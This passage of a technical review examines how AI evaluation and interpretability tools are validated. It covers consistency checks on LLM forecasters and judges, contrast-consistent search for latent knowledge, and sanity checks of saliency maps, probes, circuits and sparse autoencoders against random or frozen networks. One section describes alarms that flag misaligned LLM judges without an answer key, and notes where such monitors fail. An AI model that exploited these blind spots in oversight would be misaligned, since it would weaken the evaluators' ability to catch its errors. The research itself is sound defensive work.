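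Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though these results are now dated. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, but GPT-4's sums were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also failed 58.8% of checks on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). This rate is not comparable to the 10.9% because the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a failure.

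When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, negation failures fell to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In 78 of 1,560 cases in a separate test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 denied a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

### Later checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules. They also measure contradictions by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market where prices move as the bettor trades. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its negation, the profit is

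V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 get a score of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 get 0.023. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 get 0.057, although their total misses 1 by 0.10, the same as the first pair's. An error of a few points raises the score more when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. Paleka and colleagues also asked whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The correlation between violations and the Brier score depended on the rule. For the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), it was 0.92 on questions from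 prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

One reason may be that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation. It fails the conditional probability rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

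Newer models still contradict themselves, but the results vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of its models did very well on two simple checks. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 overlapping questions about a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

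The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At least one of Mistral's forecasts would typically have to move by 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Even GPT-OSS became significantly less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Asking it all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated the contradictions. Separate sessions are a harder test because a model that sees every question together can make its numbers add up.

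In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on a rule that takes more reasoning. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and that the source's report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 40% chance if it isn't. To be consistent, the model should give the report a 75% chance of being true overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75). Potash asked for each number separately and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was several times larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, even though nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1.

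Some of these gaps are noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but when Potash reworded the questions, most of GLM's gaps scattered around zero while many of Gemini's persisted, so averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gaps much more than Gemini's.

### Preferences that form a circle

A judge can also contradict itself by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it is comparing overall quality, at least one of these verdicts is wrong. Such cycles matter in benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed baseline, because changing the baseline can change the ranking.

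A simple calculation shows what rate to expect from a bad judge. Suppose three answers have a true order and the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A cycle occurs if it errs only when comparing the best answer with the worst, or errs on both of the other comparisons but not on that one. The probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A judge that flips a coin (*e* = 0.5) produces cycles in 25% of triples, while a judge that is always wrong (*e* = 1) produces none because it exactly reverses the true order.

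*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judge models from 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in 21–23% of triples, close to the rate expected from coin flips. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the models that wrote the answers differed clearly in ability, and 8.5% when all three were similar. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the overall results of 20 models. The ranking still depended on which model was the baseline. Comparing every pair of models instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

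Later studies report widely varying rates of cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges had average rates of only 0.8–4.1%, but at least a third of the documents had one or more cycles. Ten answers form 120 triples, so even a 2% rate means more than two cycles per document on average.

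Many contradictions involve presentation order or ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) removed every verdict that changed with the order of the summaries, then found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining triples. But this filter also removes many of the close comparisons where cycles are most likely. For GPT-OSS-120B, with the article placed before the summaries, only 352 of 800 triples were left, and six of them were cycles.

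*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties cause 85–90% of violations. For example, a judge may call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but prefer A to C. These verdicts contradict each other if a tie means exact equality, but not if it means "too close to call", because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

A cycle can also arise when a judge combines several sensible rankings, an explanation that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity. If it prefers whichever answer in a pair ranks higher on at least two of these criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These verdicts don't identify a best answer, even though each ranking is coherent.

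Developers can avoid cycles by having the judge score each answer separately and then comparing the scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that these comparisons are transitive by construction. Even random scores cannot form a cycle, so developers cannot learn anything about the judge from the absence of cycles.

### The no-knowledge alarm

Verdicts from two judges can contradict each other as well. Suppose two judges answer yes or no on the same 100 items and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, one judge is right and the other is wrong. If *w* is the number of items that both get wrong, their errors add up to

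E₁ + E₂ = 30 + 2w.

The judges therefore make at least 30 errors between them. If both were more than 85% accurate, they would make at most 14 errors each, or 28 in total. So even without knowing any of the right answers, we can conclude that at least one judge is no more than 85% accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this idea. A user sets a minimum accuracy for each type of verdict, and a program checks every possible number of items of each type in the unknown answer key. The alarm goes off if no answer key would let all the judges meet the minimum.

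This can work even with only each judge's totals. Suppose one judge says yes to 80 of 100 items and another says yes to 20. If the correct answer is yes for 50 items, the first judge can be right on at most 20 of the 50 no items, and the second on at most 20 of the 50 yes items. If there are fewer true yes items, the first judge's maximum falls below 40%, and if there are more, the second judge's does. So whatever the answer key is, at least one judge gets no more than 40% right on one of the two types of item.

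The alarm does not show which judge is at fault, and it cannot detect *w*. Two judges that agree on all 100 items could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. This is a serious gap for LLM judges, which often make the same mistakes, as described earlier. Totals alone reveal even less than an item-by-item comparison, because two judges that each mark 50 items "yes" might have marked completely different ones.

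The proof also assumes that every item has a right answer. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), a longer treatment, applies the same test to the human experts who write answer keys. Two experts who agree on 80% of cases cannot both be right more than 90% of the time. If that limit seems too low for real experts, some of the questions may not have a right answer.

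### Consistent answers that are wrong

The main objection to all these checks is that consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. The objection has been most damaging to a method meant to use consistency to find out what a language model knows.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced this method, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations, without telling it any right answers:

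1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run both through the model and record its activations. Adjust them to remove the general difference between texts ending in "Yes" and "No".
3. Have the probe assign each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".
4. Train the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over many questions:

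L = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. The paper argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy this requirement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, but it answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters. Swapping the probe's two outputs also leaves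 the loss unchanged, so a probe that is always right has the same loss as one that is always wrong.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a simple linear probe, which may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many of the 50 training runs, it instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

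A more realistic version added a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

They also compared CCS with a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little to CCS's success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by removing prominent but irrelevant features from the activations before training. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency rules would be enough, because a model can also represent other people's beliefs, which can be just as consistent as its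 own.

### What a contradiction is still worth

The proof makes a pass weak evidence, but a failure still proves that something is wrong. The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. In Potash's test, the gap between the direct and calculated answers cannot exceed the sum of their errors, so a gap of 0.5 on the test's log-odds scale means at least one answer is off by 0.25 or more.

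Larger gaps also went with larger errors in the direct answer, with a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62 for each of the seven models. For the models with more than a handful of gaps above 0.5, the average error on the questions with those gaps was 2.6 to 4.8 times the error on questions with gaps of 0.1 or less. A user who doesn't know any of the answers could therefore still use large gaps to choose which questions to send to a person for review.

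Deciding which answer to correct is harder. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly, the calculated answer was usually closer to the truth. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer had the smaller average error, so a rule that always trusted one kind of answer would improve one model's verdicts and worsen the other's.

Splitting the difference lowers the total error of two contradictory forecasts, but it can make one of them worse. If an evaluator gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.55 that it won't, changing these to 0.525 and 0.475 lowers their total squared error by about 0.011 whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the forecast that it would happen gets worse, and that may be the only one the user cares about.

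Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared ways of correcting a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1. They generated related questions for each original one, such as its negation, and had the system forecast them all. Their own method trains a small language model to revise the forecasts after reading the system's reasoning on every related question. The table shows how the Brier score and one measure of inconsistency changed, so negative numbers are improvements:

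| Correction | Brier score | Violations of the rule that probabilities sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Move forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Use a language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use the trained model | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four, and one made the forecasts worse. The trained model's advantage came partly from the reasoning, since its Brier score improved by only 2.7% without it. Its training also rewarded accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known, which gave it information about actual outcomes that consistency alone cannot provide.

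## Interpretability methods applied to networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a null case for any tool meant to show what a network has learned. Researchers run the whole method on such a network and check whether it still returns an explanation. Another version uses a network trained on shuffled labels. That network can memorize each example's label, but it can't learn a real relationship between examples and labels, because shuffling has destroyed that relationship.

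### Image explanations that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed both tests. A *saliency map* marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest one is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where *x* is the image and *S* is the classifier's score for a class. It shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient × input multiplies this map by the pixel values. Integrated Gradients does much the same after averaging the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank one to the real one. Guided BackProp discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer to make a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided BackProp.

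The researchers took Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output end back to the input. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals:

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Guided BackProp, Guided GradCAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
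| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Outline stays, but positive and negative values scramble | Mixed |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. Guided BackProp's maps did change in this test, but they still marked most of the digit, so a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

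The mixed results come from multiplying the gradient by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. The digit's outline therefore appears in the map even if the classifier ignores it. The rank correlation between old and new maps stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero when they included them.

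Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They also explained this similarity for a network with a single layer of small filters. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which filter positions around it are active, and that pattern changes at an edge but stays the same across a uniform area.

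### When a random network gives the right map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this test can fail a sound method. If a photograph shows one centered object, the object is the right thing to highlight, and even a random network may respond to it more than to the background. The maps from the trained and random networks could then be similar because both are correct.

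One study used tasks where a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided BackProp highlighted only that photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. Guided BackProp therefore responds to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks.

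That is a fair correction to the 2018 conclusion, but it doesn't make the method useful on ordinary photographs. A map that stays the same after someone destroys the classifier's weights can't help a developer find a fault in them, even if the map is right. Most of the new evidence is also example maps compared by eye, the practice that Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both passed their version.

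Another difficulty is deciding how different two maps should be. Maps from unrelated networks can still overlap, because the networks share a design and process the same image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) addresses this for its own attribution method by measuring the distance between the explanations of two independently randomized networks. It recommends comparing the distance between a trained and a randomized network with that figure rather than with the largest possible distance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists failed sanity checks among the common faults of attribution methods.

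### Sentiment in a random language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to language. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages vary, and checked whether each direction, at each layer, correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

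The correlations, like the dead salmon's active voxels, come from running many tests without a correction, so the standard corrections should easily remove them.

A probe's success on a random network need not be a coincidence. The network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn which vectors go with which sentiment label. Only the probe has learned about sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove this effect, because the activations really do differ. The researcher has to check whether the probe does better on the trained network than on random ones.

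### A test against randomized networks

The paper turns this comparison into a hypothesis test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make *B* randomized versions of the network with the same architecture, and run the whole method on each.
3. Count the randomized networks that score at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

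If 3 of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, the smallest value possible with 100 networks. Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of randomized networks.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 randomized networks for each. *Z* is how many standard deviations a score is from the average it is compared with.

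| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Large effects at every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers better, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160M | Z ≈ 100 at the word embeddings | Z ≈ 25 at the final layers |

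The two place-name figures refer to different layers, so they don't measure how much the test shrinks a single effect. The randomized versions in that experiment kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. The probe could predict about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from these embeddings alone. It could predict about 38% after the randomized layers and slightly more after the trained ones. Most of the geographical information was therefore available before the first layer, but the trained layers made a real contribution.

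The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over the randomized networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made the difference significant.

A random network can pass a comparison with fully randomized networks up to 5% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon result can survive this comparison is slightly too strong. A researcher who tests 12 layers gives the network 12 chances to pass. The simplest correction would require p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which takes at least 239 randomized networks; 100 cannot produce a value that low. The paper notes that 20 networks can produce a p below 0.05, but that is enough only for a single test.

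### Encoded, learned or computed

The main objection to using random networks as null cases is that their activations still carry information about the input. If a probe reads sentiment from a random network, the activations do encode sentiment in the sense that a classifier can recover it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point. It warns against inferring that most of BERT's layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

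A random network is therefore a null case for some claims and not for others:

| Claim about a property | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| A classifier can read it from the activations | The same probe trained on shuffled labels |
| Training put it there | The same network with all its weights randomized |
| The layers added to what the embeddings carried | Randomized layers with the trained embeddings |
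| The network uses it | An experiment that changes the activations and checks the output |

Researchers have known for years that decoding information from a network does not show that the network learned or uses it. The paper cites work from 2018 and 2019 that recovered linguistic information from randomized networks with surprising accuracy, and a 2021 study in which Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can detect properties a model encodes but never uses.

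*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Many of these may reflect imprecise wording rather than bad results, because a word such as "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a cause. Careful wording still leaves the practical problem of separating a network's computation from the structure of its data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, lists this problem as open.

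### Circuits and causal abstraction

Some methods experiment on the network itself, which might make them seem safer. A *circuit* is a set of components thought to perform a task, and researchers test it by switching off everything else. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm and look for parts of the network that play the role of its variables. They then copy activations from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

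Interpretability methods have produced explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, explain random networks too. One reason is that these methods may search for a flexible mapping between the algorithm and the activations. A flexible enough mapping can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a probe can.

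A small example from the paper shows why several explanations can fit equally well. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher switches off either component, the network still gives the right output through the other. "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" therefore all pass as circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are interchangeable.

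A different experiment shows which circuit is correct. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit "B alone" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only the full circuit.

Comparing the results with random networks could not have distinguished these circuits, because all three reproduce the network's normal output perfectly. Trained language models can have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared 7,561 circuit analyses of one model on one task. About 48% attributed the behavior to early layers and 44% to late layers. Two analyses picked at random differed on the layers or the circuit's size 73% of the time.

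### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If *x* is the vector of activations, the autoencoder calculates

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The *encoder*, W_enc, determines which features are active and how strongly. The function *f* sets most of the values in *z* to zero. The *decoder*, W_dec, gives each feature a direction, and adding up the active directions should approximately reproduce *x*.

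An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to describe each one from texts that activate it. To score a description, they show it to a language model along with texts in which certain words are marked, and ask whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A high average score looks like evidence that the autoencoder has found meaningful concepts in the network.

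In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized copies. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder for interpretability. In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones.

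The scoring method doesn't give high scores to everything, however. Another control used the trained network but replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the same word had a different vector each time. Scores fell nearly to chance. A random network's features seem to be easy to describe because a given word always starts from the same vector. A description such as "active on the word *Tuesday*" is simple and can be perfectly accurate.

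Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different words,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word *t* (strictly, on a token, which may be part of a word). A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random ones it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way. The researchers call this measure preliminary, since a feature can respond to many words without representing anything abstract.

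The objection about encoded information applies here too, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the input is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz. A random layer that multiplies it by a matrix *W* produces Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active features in new directions. An autoencoder that recovers *z* describes the random network correctly, so a high average score doesn't show that a network has learned a computation.

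The size of the network also matters. Random copies of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly, and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed in larger models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. A developer who checked a scoring method only on a small network could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe to use on a large one.

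### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. If the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned a network's features, they reasoned, a version that can't learn them properly should do much worse. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

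- The *Frozen Decoder* has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- The *Frozen Encoder* has random weights that fix what each feature responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* starts with random directions that can move a little. The cosine between each direction and its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle.

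The researchers measured explained variance, which is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. To test interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features and then predict which texts would activate them. For probing, they looked for the single feature that best detects a concept, such as the programming language of some code. For editing, they changed feature values to alter one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

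The headline comparison is 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, with the frozen score first each time. But these scores don't belong to a single frozen autoencoder. The fuller results for one type of autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, are:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
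| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is worse at probing. Choosing the best frozen version for each measure makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

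The scores also have a high baseline. Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing test. The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Consistent with this, one frozen autoencoder for Llama-3-8B that explained none of the variance scored exactly 0.500 on probing and 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527 on editing.

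On Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's margin above the 0.5 floor is 87% of the trained autoencoder's on probing but only about 25% on editing. On Llama and on a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the editing comparisons there are barely informative.

Statistical tests also suggest that "match", the word Korznikov and colleagues use for their baselines, is too strong. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two versions are equal. The paper's main conclusion still holds, that a good probing score can't prove an autoencoder has found the network's features if random directions achieve most of the same score.

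### What the frozen versions can still learn

The frozen autoencoders are not strictly null cases, because their other parts still train. This matters most for interpretability and probing, which depend only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines when a feature is active, so an autoencoder with a Frozen Decoder can learn excellent detectors for real concepts even though its decoder maps them to meaningless directions.

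Two other studies show that a feature's decoder direction does not determine which inputs activate it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) finds that a decoder can contain the right direction for a feature while the encoder almost never activates it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the encoder's weights among the features and leaves every decoder direction unchanged. Comparing directions alone would not distinguish the shuffled features from the originals, although they respond to different inputs.

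The Frozen Encoder is a better null case for these two measures. It kept 62% of the trained advantage on probing, and roughly 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of features alone can explain some of this. Among 73,728 random features, a few are likely to align with any given concept. As with the salmon's voxels, this is a search over many candidates, but the feature it finds may be a real detector because the activations come from a trained model that already separates many concepts.

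The Soft-Frozen Decoder raises a different question, which is how much a direction can learn within a cosine limit of 0.8. A direction of length 1 at the limit can be written as

w = 0.8s + 0.6u,

where *s* is the random starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose *u*, so the feature can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore a great deal of learning.

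Korznikov and colleagues argue that the limit rules out meaningful features. They calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that no feature is likely to point exactly along a chosen direction, but it doesn't rule out features that point partly that way.

Their better reply is an experiment with tighter limits. The second column below is the largest possible share of *u*, calculated as √(1 − limit²):

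| Cosine limit | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(The last row differs from the Frozen Decoder in the previous table because its random directions are spread evenly, as in the other rows, instead of following the spread of real activations.)

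The probing score hardly depends on the limit, which fits the explanation that it comes mainly from the encoder. The editing score falls only slightly as the limit tightens to 0.95, but drops sharply when the directions can't move at all. A small learned part seems to be enough for most of the editing score, so the Soft-Frozen result is poor evidence that random directions can edit a model well.

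The researchers also observed that ordinary autoencoders learn in a similar way at first. After 5% of its training, one autoencoder still had most of its directions close to their random starting points, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Good reconstruction therefore needs little change in the directions, whatever they learn later.

### Using the baselines on new autoencoders

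Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three frozen versions on the same data and report the gap between the new design and the frozen versions on each measure.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes how the encoder scores features, which raises the probing result on Qwen3-8B from 0.667 to about 0.81 with almost no change in interpretability. This gain is several times the gap between the trained and Frozen Decoder versions on Gemma, so the probing test can clearly detect some differences between autoencoders. But the new scoring rule might also help random features, so testing frozen versions of the same design would show how much of the gain depends on learning.

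A difference of 0.01 between trained and frozen editing scores needs similar care, because it could easily come from the strength of the edits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared two ways of calculating feature values for the same autoencoder. A reference edit changed the model's preferred answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers made the alternative edit the same size as the reference, it missed 11 of those changes and added one. When they matched the edits by overall effect on the model's output instead, the two edits produced the same decision every time.

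Explained variance separated trained from frozen autoencoders every time, but *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is the most trustworthy of the measures. Its metamorphic test checks whether a feature stays active when someone paraphrases the text. Raising the number of features that could be active at once from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

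## Interpretability tools tested on planted and withheld information

Testing an interpretability tool on a random network shows whether it reports structure that training never produced. To test whether it also finds real structure, researchers plant something in a network, or in artificial activations, and check whether the tool recovers it. The opposite check uses text that the network has not read yet, so a tool that reads the network's activations at that point can only guess what comes next.

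### Known features in artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues, who built the frozen autoencoders described earlier, also tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated each one as a feature. An artificial activation is the sum of the features that are active,

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Each autoencoder had room for 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data.

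A true feature counts as recovered if one of the autoencoder's directions has a cosine above 0.8 with it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for such a match, because the best of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35. The researchers tried one version of the data in which all features were equally common and another in which some were far more common than others:

| Type of autoencoder | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
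|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, so that score did not reflect that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features in every activation.

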